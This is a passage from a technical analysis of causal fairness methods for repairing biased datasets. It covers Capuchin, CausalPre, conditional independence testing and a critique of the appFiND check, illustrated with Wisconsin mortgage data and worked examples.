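| Engineering | 44 of 80 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Literature | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
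| Whole college | 52 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The gap within each department falls from 25 points to zero, but an overall gap of 18 points remains because most women applied to the more selective department. The repair would therefore fail an unconditional test. To close the overall gap too, a repair would have to favour women within a department or make Literature at least as easy to get into as Engineering.

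The same arithmetic limits how large a legitimate approval gap can be. In the Wisconsin mortgage data, high debt ratios are 7.3 points more common among Black applicants than among White applicants. If debt ratio is the only admissible variable, it can account for a gap of at most 7.3 points, which would occur if lenders approved everyone with a low ratio and nobody with a high one. The actual gap is 19.3 points, so a correct repair would have to remove at least 12 points.

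### Justifiable fairness

Salimi and colleagues call their goal justifiable fairness and define it through interventions. A model is justifiably fair if changing only the protected attribute never affects the distribution of its predictions when the admissible variables are fixed for everyone. This must hold whatever the fixed values are and whichever other variables, if any, are also fixed. Justifiable fairness is guaranteed if every path of arrows from the protected attribute to the prediction in the causal graph passes through an admissible variable.

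This definition concerns causes, but a dataset contains only frequencies, which may not reflect those causes. Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented colleges. In College I, both departments select on hobbies that differ by gender. Department A admits 16 of 20 men and 16 of 80 women, while department B admits 16 of 80 men and 16 of 20 women. The college as a whole admits 32% of each group, so an unconditional test on the outcome detects no dependence on gender, although the admission rates for men and women differ by 60 percentage points in each department.

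College II admits people only on their qualifications, and half of each gender is qualified. Department A admits all 10 of its male applicants and 40 of its 50 female applicants, while department B admits 40 of 90 men and 10 of 50 women. Men are admitted at higher rates in both departments, although nobody discriminated. Gender and qualifications both influenced where people applied, so the men and women within a department are not equally qualified. If the data has no column for qualifications, a test conditional on department wrongly indicates discrimination, and a repair that enforces equal rates within departments damages data that contained none.

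A conditional test also cannot establish fairness to individuals. Suppose an admissions office tosses a coin for each applicant, admitting only men on heads and only women on tails. About half of each group gets in, so the data passes the test. But every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been the other gender, and the data would reveal this only if it included the coin tosses.

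### Capuchin's repair and its measure

Salimi and colleagues' repair system, Capuchin, needs a list of admissible variables but no causal graph. It inserts and deletes rows until the outcome is independent of the protected attribute and all inadmissible variables, given the admissible ones. The simplest version gives everyone with the same admissible values the same outcome rate. The repaired figures for the invented college above come from this version.

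A more flexible version uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many logical conditions as it can, to find a repair that changes few rows. Salimi and colleagues prove that a model trained on the repaired data is justifiably fair if it closely reproduces the probabilities in that data. The guarantee applies to new people only if their other characteristics also relate to the admissible variables as they do in the repaired data.

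Salimi and colleagues measure what remains with the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), which compares the two groups' odds of a good outcome among people with the same admissible values. In the invented Engineering department, men's odds before the repair are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 and women's are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, so the ratio is 2.85. In Literature it is 3.78. After the repair both ratios are 1, which means no measured discrimination. Researchers usually rescale the ROD so that 0 means no discrimination and 1 is the maximum.

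Salimi and colleagues pool the ratios from all levels into one figure, which can hide discrimination. In College I the ratio is 16 in one department and 1/16 in the other, and the standard methods of pooling odds ratios give exactly 1. A checker should therefore look at the ratio for each level as well. Salimi and colleagues' proof that a ROD of 1 is equivalent to justifiable fairness applies only to data that is faithful to the causal graph, meaning that no independence in the data arises from effects that happen to cancel.

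They tested Capuchin on two standard datasets. Adult contains 48,000 US census records, with high income as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. COMPAS contains 7,000 records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, with reoffending as the outcome and race as the protected attribute. In Adult, they treated occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible, but not marital status. The income column gives household income for married people, and a larger share of the men than of the women in the file are married. They repaired only the training data and calculated the ROD of the models' predictions on unrepaired test data.

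Every version of the repair reduced the ROD. On Adult, a partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. The remaining differences were mostly not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of success when the groups compared are small. On Adult, they generally favoured women, so the repairs may have overcorrected.

Salimi and colleagues also ran the disparate impact remover and another repair aimed at demographic parity on a simplified version of COMPAS. Both brought the overall rates closer together but increased the ROD, though not always significantly. Removing an overall gap can therefore create gaps between comparable people.

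### How CausalPre's authors judge a repair

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) object in *CausalPre* that Capuchin pursues conditional independence even if this distorts the rest of the data. In their example, an employer prefers men to women for manual labour, regardless of strength. A repair could make hiring independent of gender given strength by recording every man as strong and every woman as weak. Each level of strength would then contain only one gender, so a conditional test would have no gender gap to measure and would miss the problem. A checker can catch it by comparing how gender relates to strength before and after the repair.

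CausalPre generates new values for every column from distributions estimated on the original data. The relationships among the features stay roughly the same, but the label now depends directly only on admissible variables and variables unrelated to the protected attribute. Zheng and colleagues tested it on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, a larger census file with 196,130 rows and 28 columns. They trained three types of model on the repaired data and measured AUC and ROD on unmodified test data.

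Zheng and colleagues call a repair invalid if it gives a higher ROD than the original data, or a lower AUC than deleting the protected and inadmissible columns. The second condition is a useful minimum, because deletion is much easier than repair. Capuchin's versions often failed this standard, while CausalPre met it throughout. On Census-KDD, CausalPre reduced the ROD by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks, while lowering the AUC by less than 0.7%. They attribute the smaller reductions to the stronger models picking up more detailed correlations, including spurious ones. A good result with logistic regression may therefore not hold for the model a lender uses.

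They also measured how far each repair moved the data from the original distribution. On Adult, CausalPre distorted the data less than half as much as one version of Capuchin and less than 30% as much as the other. Low distortion is desirable only if the discrimination is confined to the labels, and on the FiND view it also affects other parts of the data.

The most direct check of CausalPre used synthetic data with six variables and a known causal graph. The researchers repaired the data with CausalPre and with other methods, inferred a graph from each result, and compared it with the true one. CausalPre kept the legitimate links and removed the unfair ones, while the other methods often deleted legitimate links or created false ones. Nobody can run this comparison on the mortgage data, because its true graph is unknown.

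### When attributes are missing or hard to classify

All of these methods assume that the relevant columns exist and that someone can sort them into admissible and inadmissible. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) considers cases where this assumption fails. A zip code can be a proxy for race, but it can also reveal that a town's only large factory is about to close, which affects whether residents can repay a loan. A student from a poor family who gets a high test score may have unusual resilience, which predicts success at university but appears in no column. Treating zip codes or test scores as inadmissible discards this useful information along with the bias.

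Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden variable that influences both the inadmissible columns and the outcome but is independent of the protected attributes. It estimates this variable from the data and lets it influence the repaired labels. To test the method, they deleted useful columns or moved them into the inadmissible group, changing one column each in Adult and COMPAS and six in Census-KDD.

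| Dataset | ROD reduction, column reclassified | Utility loss | ROD reduction, column deleted | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results on COMPAS to its small size and to the strong correlation between its useful and its sensitive information. They also found almost no dependence between the hidden variable and sex or race. That is reassuring about the estimation, but the model assumes this independence from the start. This result doesn't show whether the variable represents resilience, a local factory closure or some other pattern that happens to improve predictions.

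Columns can also be too coarse. Suppose lenders look only at the exact debt ratio, approving 70% of applicants in the lower half of the "high" category and 30% in the upper half. If 60% of the Black applicants in the category are in the upper half, compared with 40% of the White applicants, the approval rates for "high" debt are 46% and 54%. The 8-point gap looks like discrimination, but it comes entirely from differences in debt ratio within the category. Coarse categories can also hide a difference. In the simplified COMPAS data, which used very broad categories, the discrimination in the original labels was no longer statistically significant even before any repair.

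### Why no conditional test works for all continuous data

Using exact values instead of categories creates a different problem. A test is valid at the 5% level if it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever conditionally independent distribution the data comes from. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when the conditioning variable is continuous, a valid test detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

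Testing is difficult with a continuous variable because practically no two people share exactly the same value. Suppose lenders approve more White than Black applicants for loans of about $200,000. In principle, the groups' loan amounts could differ in their far decimal places, and lenders could base their decisions on those decimals. Race and approval would then be independent given the exact amount, and no finite sample could rule this out.

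To test whether approval depends on race among applicants seeking the same loan amount, a checker has to assume that approval rates and the racial mix of applicants change smoothly enough with the loan amount for a regression to estimate them. This is plausible for real lenders, but the test relies on it. Unconditional tests don't need the assumption, because they can shuffle the group labels at random to see what chance alone would produce. It is also unnecessary when the admissible variable has only a few values, since the checker can test within each value and combine the results.

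Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the necessary assumption easier to judge, the generalised covariance measure. For the mortgage data it would work as follows:

1. Predict race, coded 0 or 1, from the admissible variables, and subtract the prediction from each applicant's actual value.
2. Do the same for approval.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each applicant and average the products.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. A result far from zero is evidence of dependence.

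The test is reliable if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true probabilities, is much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people. As a rough guide, with 83,808 applications and two equally accurate regressions, each should typically be off by much less than 6 percentage points.

Passing the test does not prove independence, because the test uses only the average product of the residuals. In College I, the products in the two departments cancel exactly, so the test would miss both 60-point gaps. Testing whether the residuals are fully independent, not just uncorrelated, would be more sensitive. But that test can wrongly reject conditional independence when both residuals vary more widely at some values of the admissible variable than at others, as an example from Shah and Peters shows.

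### What data can reveal about the causal graph

Conditional tests can also check parts of a causal graph, because missing arrows imply testable patterns in the data. If race has no link to age, racial groups should have the same age distribution. If race affects approval only through debt, race and approval should be independent given debt. The Wisconsin figures already rule out this independence, since debt as recorded could explain at most 7.3 points of the gap.

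Such tests cannot check other parts of a graph. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, so no such test can contradict it. The direction of an arrow is often untestable too. A larger loan may raise an applicant's debt ratio, or a high debt ratio may limit the loan, and both can produce the same data. But fairadapt adapts variables in the order the graph gives, so the direction can change the repair.

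Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. In College II, unrecorded qualifications influenced both the choice of department and admission, and made a fair college look unfair. They could also hide discrimination. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, and the department rejected just enough of them to equalise the admission rates, a conditional test would find no dependence.

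Researchers usually deal with this by making assumptions. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use a standard graph that assumes no hidden common causes. They name this as a possible limitation, but note that methods exist for calculating a range of possible effects without that assumption. Bothmann and colleagues also acknowledge that estimating the FiND world requires assumptions about common causes of the outcome and the variables through which race acts. They suggest that people can at least judge qualitatively whether the repaired values are plausible, and leave concrete measures to future work.

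Experiments can sometimes replace an assumption. Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, study the terms that lenders set for approved loans. They assume there are no hidden common causes, but point out that lenders could vary the terms for a small group of borrowers. This would test the assumed effect of loan terms on repayment, but not the effect of race on the terms.

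### Who decides what is admissible

Salimi and colleagues leave the list of admissible variables to the user, because data cannot determine which influences are legitimate. The user is often the organisation whose decisions are in question, so it has an interest in making the list long. The test also misses discrimination that acts through an admissible variable. If a college steers women away from Engineering, a test that conditions on department will not detect the steering. In the COMPAS experiment, the number of prior convictions was admissible, so any racial bias in earlier policing and convictions that affected this number would also go undetected.

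This is a good reason to remove all effects of the protected attribute, including those through education or neighbourhood, as Bothmann and colleagues recommend. But they don't present this as a neutral default. A person's education has many causes besides race, and they accept that society must negotiate who is responsible for which causes, and that the law may one day call for methods that remove only some of these effects.

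Plecko and Bareinboim argue for removing effects selectively. They note that the business necessity defence in US employment law may permit the use of variables correlated with race. Separating the paths lets an organisation see how much each one contributes to the gap and how much accuracy is lost by removing it. In their simplest example, the protected attribute is 0 or 1 with equal probability and directly adds α to the outcome. Removing this direct effect reduces the gap in predictions by α and adds α²/2 to the mean squared error.

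Removing the indirect effect reduces accuracy more in the example because the model drops the variable that carries the effect, including variation unrelated to the protected attribute. A data repair that adjusts the variable instead of dropping it can keep that variation. Some accuracy may still be lost, but a model that predicts prejudiced decisions less accurately may be the better model.

Majumdar and colleagues propose a way to test part of this dispute with data. They distinguish an applicant's characteristics, such as income, from terms the lender sets, such as the loan's size or length. Many fairness studies treat both as features of the applicant, which can hide discrimination in the terms. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that different terms for different groups may count as discriminatory if they fail to improve repayment. This test requires repayment records, which the Wisconsin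 file lacks, and it assumes that better repayment would justify the difference.

When people disagree about which variables are admissible, a checker can report the result for several lists. For Wisconsin, the largest gap that a correct repair could leave is zero if no variable is admissible and 7.3 points if only the recorded debt category is. Each further admissible variable can raise this maximum, and a lender who wants to keep a larger gap would have to name the variables that justify it.

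## Comparing models under increasing fairness constraints

The checks so far look for traces of the protected attribute in the repaired data itself. Leininger and colleagues propose a check that uses prediction models instead. They train a series of models on the unrepaired data, each under a stronger fairness constraint than the last, and measure how well each model predicts the outcomes in the repaired data. If stronger constraints improve the predictions, they conclude that the repair worked.

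Without a repair, a fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate. The Wisconsin lenders approved Black applicants less often than White applicants, so a model predicts the lenders' decisions best if it gives Black applicants lower scores. A constraint that pushes the groups' average scores together makes those predictions worse. The size of this fairness-accuracy trade-off varies. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, compared several methods on the COMPAS reoffending records. A method that enforced only demographic parity cut the gap between the groups from 28 points to 6 and lowered accuracy from 68% to 67%. Their own method, which also aimed for equal error rates and equally reliable positive predictions, lowered accuracy to 61%.

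Accuracy in these figures means agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased. If a lender rejected a Black applicant out of prejudice, a low score for that applicant is correct in the raw data but wrong in the fair world. A constraint that raises the score corrects that mistake. Michael Wick and colleagues found in simulations in 2019 that fairness and accuracy rise together when accuracy is measured against fair labels. As the constraint tightens, the models should therefore get worse on biased test data and better on fair test data. Nobody has fair test data for Wisconsin, but a checker can test whether the models improve on the repaired test data.

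The January 2025 preprint describes this procedure without naming it. In the version published later that year, Leininger and colleagues call it appFiND and present it as one of the paper's two contributions, a method for evaluating "the quality of the FiND world approximation". The other is the theoretical argument that the trade-off disappears in the FiND world. "Quality" is a strong word here, since the check only shows whether a curve rises or falls and doesn't measure how wrong a repair is.

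### The procedure

For the mortgage data, appFiND works as follows:

1. Split the applications at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%), and make a repaired copy of the test part.
2. Choose the settings of the model by cross-validation on the unrepaired training part. Leininger and colleagues use gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.
3. Train models that minimise a penalised loss:

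   total loss = sum of the prediction losses + λ × |average score of Black applicants − average score of White applicants|

4. Find λ\*, the smallest penalty strength λ for which the gap in average scores on the test data is below 0.01, or one percentage point.
5. Train eleven models with penalty strengths of 0, 0.1λ\*, 0.2λ\* and so on up to λ\*.
6. Apply all eleven models to the raw and the repaired test data, and record each model's group gap and AUC.

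The prediction loss for an applicant is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what actually happened. The total loss adds these up over about 67,000 training applicants, while the gap cannot exceed 1. λ therefore has to be large to have any effect, and a value that suits one dataset may be useless for another. Setting the strengths as fractions of λ\* avoids this problem. Leininger and colleagues accept a gap of up to one point because a model can usually reach exactly zero only in trivial ways, such as giving everyone a score of 1. They use AUC instead of accuracy because AUC is more informative when one outcome is much more common than the other.

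Two details weaken the constraint. It compares only average scores, so a model could satisfy it by giving a few Black applicants very high scores and the rest low ones. In the FiND world, the whole distribution of scores should be the same in both groups. The search for λ\* also uses the same test data on which the gap is later measured. With about 870 Black applicants in that data, their average score has a chance error of roughly half a point, so a measured gap just under one point could be somewhat larger among new applicants.

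The same eleven models produce every curve, so if the AUC falls on the raw data and rises on the repaired data, the difference must come from the test data.

### The simulated and mortgage curves

Leininger and colleagues first tried the check on invented credit applications, for which they could also generate the fair data. In the biased version, the protected attribute affected the loan amount, the debt and the outcome. In the fair version, they drew everyone's values from the unprotected group's distributions. The two groups were about the same size. They generated 25 pairs of datasets, with 10,000 people in each dataset, and repaired the biased ones with fairadapt and with warping.

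As the fairness constraint got stronger, the AUC fell on the biased test data but rose on the fair test data and on the data from both repairs. Leininger and colleagues concluded that the outcome no longer depended on the protected attribute, that the attribute therefore had no causal effect on it, and that both repairs had approximated the FiND world.

They then ran the check on the Wisconsin mortgages. On the raw test data, the gap in average scores fell from about 20 points to almost nothing as the constraint got stronger, and the AUC fell slightly. On both repaired versions, the gap fell from about 15 points to almost nothing and the AUC rose slightly.

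The AUC rose more after warping but was higher from the start after fairadapt, so which repair looked better would depend on whether they were judged by the size of the rise or the level of the AUC. Leininger and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences and look only at the direction of the curve. The AUC was higher on the raw data than on the repaired data throughout, but they warn that this is no reason to prefer raw data for evaluation.

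This is a weaker standard than the one they started with. They wrote that a repair succeeds if the repaired data shows "the same increase in performance" as the fair data. They could compare the two curves in the simulation, but there is no fair curve for Wisconsin, so any increase counts as success.

The 15-point gap on the repaired data suggests that the models used race itself as an input. After either repair, Black and White applicants have similar loan amounts, purposes and debt ratios, so a model using only these features should give both groups similar average scores. If the models did use race, the constraint works mainly by reducing its direct effect on the scores, and the AUC rises because race no longer helps to predict the repaired approvals.

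Many lenders would leave race out of the model. On well-repaired data, such a model's scores would be almost equal across the groups before any constraint, so the constraint would have little to correct and the curve could be flat after a perfect repair. A checker should therefore include race in the models used for the check, even if the lender's own model does not.

### Why the mortgage curves hardly move

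Leininger and colleagues attribute the small fall on the raw data to the small share of Black applicants. AUC compares pairs of approved and rejected applicants, so the effect of that share depends on those pairs. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) separates within-group from cross-group comparisons and calls the share of cross-group comparisons that a model gets right xAUC. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) expresses the overall AUC as an average of the within-group and cross-group figures, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

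For Wisconsin, the approval rates and group sizes give these shares:

| Approved applicant | Rejected applicant | Share of pairs, original data | Share of pairs, warped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| White | Black | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Black | White | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Black | Black | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Only about a tenth of the pairs compare a Black applicant with a White one, whereas half would if the two groups had equal sizes and equal approval rates. If the constraint raises all Black applicants' scores relative to White applicants' scores without changing the order within either group, only these cross-group pairs can change order.

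Raising Black applicants' scores has two effects on the AUC that partly cancel. More approved Black applicants score above rejected White applicants, which raises the AUC, but more rejected Black applicants also score above approved White applicants, which lowers it.

A rough calculation shows how much the constraint could raise the AUC after an accurate repair. Suppose the scores of approved and of rejected applicants follow bell curves, the model has an AUC of 0.71 within each group, and without a constraint it scores Black applicants 15 points lower on average. The unconstrained model would then rank an approved Black applicant above a rejected White applicant 46% of the time, and an approved White applicant above a rejected Black applicant 88% of the time. With the constraint, both figures would be 71%, which raises their average by 3.6 points. Only a tenth of the pairs compare applicants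 from different groups, so the overall AUC would rise by just 0.0035. If the groups were equally large, it would rise by about 0.018.

An accurate repair should therefore produce a small rise in AUC in Wisconsin, so the small size of the rise is not evidence against the repair. It is, however, harder to distinguish from chance. A single AUC measured on a test set of 16,800 people has a standard error of about 0.004, which is as large as the expected rise. Comparisons between models are more precise than this, because all the models score the same people and much of the error cancels out. A checker should still calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the unconstrained and the fully constrained model, and repeat the procedure with several random splits.

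Reporting the two cross-group figures separately would make the effect much easier to see. In the rough calculation, they start 42 points apart and end up equal, while the overall AUC changes only in the third decimal place.

### Bad repairs that pass

Leininger and colleagues argue that the curve should rise if the test data reflects the fair world, and they conclude that a rising curve shows that the repaired data reflects the fair world. This conclusion does not follow, because other kinds of data can also make the curve rise.

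In this example, groups A and B have four people each. A model gives group A scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the top two are positive. Group B gets 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 without a constraint, and 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25 with one, which reduces the gap in average scores from 0.30 to 0.05. For simplicity, the repairs below change only the labels in group B, so the scores stay the same.

| Members of group B that the repair marks positive | AUC without constraint | AUC with constraint |
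|---|---|---|
| The top two | 15/16 | 16/16 |
| The second and third | 11/16 | 12/16 |
| The top three | 12/15 | 14/15 |

Suppose the top two members of group B would be positive in the fair world. Marking those two as positive is a perfect repair. Marking the second and third instead gives the group the right positive rate, but includes one wrong person and leaves out the top-ranked one. Marking the top three goes too far, giving group B a higher positive rate than group A. The AUC rises in all three cases, so all three repairs pass.

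The check catches some failures. If the data still marked nobody in group B as positive, the AUC would fall from 12/12 to 11/12. If a repair marked the bottom two members of group B as positive, reversing the order within the group, the AUC would stay at 8/16. But a steeper rise does not indicate a better repair, since marking all four members of group B as positive produces the largest increase of any repair here, from 7/12 to 9/12.

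The AUC does not show which repair is correct either. The repair that marks the top two has the highest AUC only because it agrees with the model's ranking of group B, which the model learned from biased data. Rank-preserving repairs, such as the warping method of Bothmann and colleagues, are designed to produce the same kind of agreement. If discrimination had changed the order within group B, the second and third people might be the ones who deserved a positive outcome, and marking the top two would be wrong despite the perfect AUC.

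Similar failures could occur in Wisconsin. Suppose a repair discarded the Black applicants' outcomes and approved 67.9% of these applicants by lottery. Under the assumptions of the rough calculation, the AUC would still rise by about 0.001 between no constraint and the full constraint. The lottery ignores everything about the applicants, but it makes approval independent of race, so a model that marks down Black applicants does worse than one that doesn't. If the repair instead approved every Black applicant, the AUC would rise by about 0.018, five times as much as with the accurate repair.

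An imperfect repair also passed in a real case. Fairadapt produced a rising curve in Wisconsin even though it left about half of the gap in high debt ratios. The constraint changes the models' scores, and the remaining 3.6-point gap in this one feature has little effect on whether those scores fit the repaired approvals better or worse.

Reweighing would probably also pass, even though it leaves the gap in debt ratios. A checker who weighted each pair by the applicants' weights would again find that giving Black applicants lower scores no longer improved performance. The disparate impact remover would probably fail, because models that use race can still exploit the approval gap it leaves. Leininger and colleagues suggest testing such non-causal repairs in future work. If these guesses are right, the results would depend mostly on what a repair does to the outcome column, which a checker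 can see by comparing approval rates.

### Many datasets without a trade-off

The problem also arises beyond small examples. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) study datasets on which a model can be fair without losing accuracy. They call a distribution ideal if the most accurate possible model on it is also exactly fair, even when some kinds of error count more than others.

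For a single feature that follows a bell curve among the positives and among the negatives of each group, they work out exactly when the distribution is ideal for equal opportunity, which requires that people with a positive outcome have the same chance of a favourable prediction in every group. Three things must be the same in both groups:

- the distance between the average positive and the average negative person, measured in standard deviations
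- the ratio of the positives' spread to the negatives' spread
- the ratio of positives to negatives

The same conditions also guarantee demographic parity, but they don't limit how far apart the two groups are. Suppose credit scores in the first group average 700 for creditworthy people and 600 for the rest, while in the second group they average 500 and 400. Half of each group is creditworthy, and scores have a standard deviation of 50 within each of these four subgroups. The most accurate model that uses group membership approves people above 650 in the first group and above 450 in the second. It approves half of each group and makes the same share of errors in both, so there is no trade-off. But the credit score alone predicts a person's group with a balanced error of 8%. In the strict FiND world, the score would carry no information about the group.

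Sharma and colleagues construct several ideal distributions from the same biased one. One method changes only the disadvantaged group, and another changes the positives and negatives of both groups. The resulting distributions can differ considerably even though none has a trade-off, so we cannot tell from the absence of a trade-off which, if any, is the fair world.

They choose the candidate closest to the original data, and suggest that the distance could measure how biased the data is. Closeness is a sensible goal for someone who wants to change the data as little as possible, but it is a doubtful guide to the fair world, because discrimination may have changed the data by much more than the minimum needed to create a trade-off.

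The other half of the argument, that the curve rises on a fair test set, is more plausible but not guaranteed. A model can also reach parity by making its scores less informative for everyone, which would lower the AUC on any data. Sharma and colleagues cite theorems showing that a constrained model trained on biased data recovers the best model for the fair data, but these theorems hold only under particular conditions.

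### What the shape of the curve can add

Leininger and colleagues train eleven models but draw their conclusion from the overall trend. The shape of the curve contains more information. If a repair closed only half of the Wisconsin approval gap, for example, the model that best fit the repaired data would still score Black applicants somewhat lower. As the constraint tightened, the AUC would rise to a peak at an intermediate level and then fall, perhaps to about where it started, so comparing only the two ends of the curve would miss the peak.

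A checker could detect overshooting by continuing past parity. It would penalise the distance from a chosen gap instead of from zero, and move that target until the models favour Black applicants. The AUC should stop rising at about parity if the repair was accurate, and keep rising if it overshot. In the illustration, raising group B's scores by another 0.1 puts its average 5 points above group A's. The AUC then stays at 16/16 if the repair marked the top two and at 12/16 if it marked the second and third, but rises from 14/15 to 15/15 if it marked the top three.

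This extension can detect when a repair produces the wrong number of positive labels, but not when it gives them to the wrong people. Counting the approvals in the repaired data would reveal most overshoots more easily, since the target in the strict FiND world is equal approval rates. The curve is more useful when a repair changes the features and labels together, because it tests whether they still fit each other.

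The within-group AUCs are more useful than the overall AUC for checking whether the repair helped the right people. Pairs of Black applicants make up only 0.3% of all pairs in Wisconsin, so the overall AUC would barely change if the repair scrambled their order. The AUC among Black applicants, however, would be about 0.5 after the lottery, compared with 0.71 among White applicants. Even with only 870 Black applicants in the test set, the standard error of their AUC is about 0.02, so a difference this large would be easy to detect.

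A low AUC among Black applicants is a reason to examine the repair, but it doesn't prove that the repair failed. If discrimination changed how Black applicants rank relative to each other, a correct repair would approve people whom the models rank low, and a rank-preserving repair would get a higher AUC than the correct one.

A curve that falls on the repaired data is stronger evidence than one that rises. Under the strict FiND definition, race should not help predict the outcome, and a fall suggests that it still does. But the curve may also fall because the constraint made the scores less informative. A checker should rule this out before rejecting the repair, for example by looking at the AUC within each group. If that AUC also drops sharply, the constraint has damaged the ranking, and the fall may have nothing to do with the repair.

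### The limits of the method

Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of race on approval as unjust. If some effects are legitimate, appFiND can wrongly reject a correct repair. In Wisconsin, counting the debt category as admissible could justify a gap of up to 7.3 points. On correctly repaired data, the curve might then peak at a gap of that size and fall as the constraint pushed the models to parity. An insufficient repair would produce the same hump, so one could tell the two apart only by deciding which effects are legitimate. Leininger and colleagues suggest extending the work to such cases with fairness measures that allow for admissible variables.

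They also assume a known causal graph, which both repairs need but appFiND does not. They add that if there are hidden common causes or selection bias, no graph of this type with only the recorded variables can describe the data correctly. The check does little to catch such errors, because a repair based on a wrong graph can still bring the approval rates close together, and when it does, the curve will usually rise.

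Race is the only protected attribute in their mortgage study. They mention that gender could be another, but their graph treats it as a background variable like age, so the repair leaves its effects in place. A constraint on race alone can also hide what happened to smaller groups. Suppose half of the Black applicants are women, and men and women both start with an approval rate of 48.6%. A repair could leave the women's rate unchanged and raise the men's to about 87%. Black applicants as a whole would then have the White approval rate, and the curve could rise even though the repair did nothing for Black women. A checker can look for this by running appFiND separately for Black women and Black men, comparing each group with White applicants. However, each comparison would include only about 430 Black applicants in the test set.

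Their graphs have just a handful of variables, and their only real dataset is the mortgage file from one state. They ask for tests on larger graphs and more datasets, and warn that trusting the results too much could do harm.

Later papers have cited the study without testing the check. Jiang and Dobriban, for example, mention it only in a list of methods that remove the data's dependence on the protected attribute. The most useful next test would be to run appFiND on repairs with known faults, such as a missing arrow in the graph, a lottery or an overshoot, in a simulation where the fair data is available. The original simulation included only two repairs, and Leininger and colleagues judged both successful, so it can't be used to estimate how often a bad repair would pass.

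## Measuring a model trained on the repaired data

People usually repair a dataset to train a model on it, so a natural check is to train that model and measure how it treats each group. What the result means depends on whether the checker used raw or repaired data for training, and which of the two they used for testing.

| Training data | Test data | Whose treatment the score describes | What counts as a correct prediction |
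|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | Applicants to a lender that repairs nothing | The lender's recorded decision |
| Raw | Repaired | Applicants in the estimated fair world, scored by an unrepaired model | The repaired decision |
| Repaired | Raw | Applicants to a lender that repairs only its training data | The lender's recorded decision |
| Repaired | Repaired | Applicants to a lender that also repairs each new application | The repaired decision |

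Demographic parity depends on a model's predictions and not on the labels, so if a repair changed only labels, a model gets the same score on raw and repaired test data. Accuracy, AUC and error rates do depend on the labels. They measure how closely the model agrees with the lenders, including their prejudices, when the test data is raw, and with the repair, including its errors, when the test data is repaired.

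### High scores on repaired test data

Leininger and colleagues trained models without a fairness constraint on each version of their data and tested them on the same version. They compared the groups on four measures: the rate of positive predictions (demographic parity), the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and precision (the share of positive predictions whose labels are also positive). Each score is 1 minus the difference between the groups, so 1 means no difference.

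| Data for training and testing | Demographic parity | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, raw | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warped | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Simulation, true fair data | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
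| Mortgages, raw | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warped | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

Both repairs brought nearly every score close to 1. The exception is precision in the simulation, which was already nearly equal across the groups and became slightly less equal. Even the true fair data scored only 0.987 on demographic parity, because two measured rates almost always differ a little by chance. With so few Black applicants in the mortgage test set, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one point, so the difference between 0.989 for fairadapt and 0.994 for warping is no reason to prefer warping.

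Leininger and colleagues conclude that the repairs overcome a well-known conflict between fairness measures. Under an impossibility theorem, a model cannot have equal error rates and equal precision across groups unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The groups have almost equal base rates in the repaired data, so the conflict largely disappears.

But the base rates are equal because the repair made them equal, and the repaired approvals then served as the correct answers for the model. If race is independent of the repaired features and labels taken together, any model that uses only those features will score 1 on all four measures, apart from chance, however badly it predicts. Even a model that approved only people asking for exactly $155,000 would do so. The scores mostly test whether training brought back a difference between races, for instance because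 the model used race as an input. They are much weaker evidence of whether the repaired approvals are right.

They still provide some information. Suppose a repair equalised the features but assigned approval labels to Black applicants at random, at the White approval rate. Take a model that doesn't use race, has an AUC of 0.71 among White applicants and approves 67.9% of each group. If its scores follow bell curves, it would approve about 77% of the White applicants with a positive label and 48% of those with a negative one. Among Black applicants, it would approve about 68% of both. Demographic parity would be perfect, but the false positive score would be only 0.80 and the false negative score 0.91. The mortgage scores of about 0.99 are therefore evidence against anything close to random labelling.

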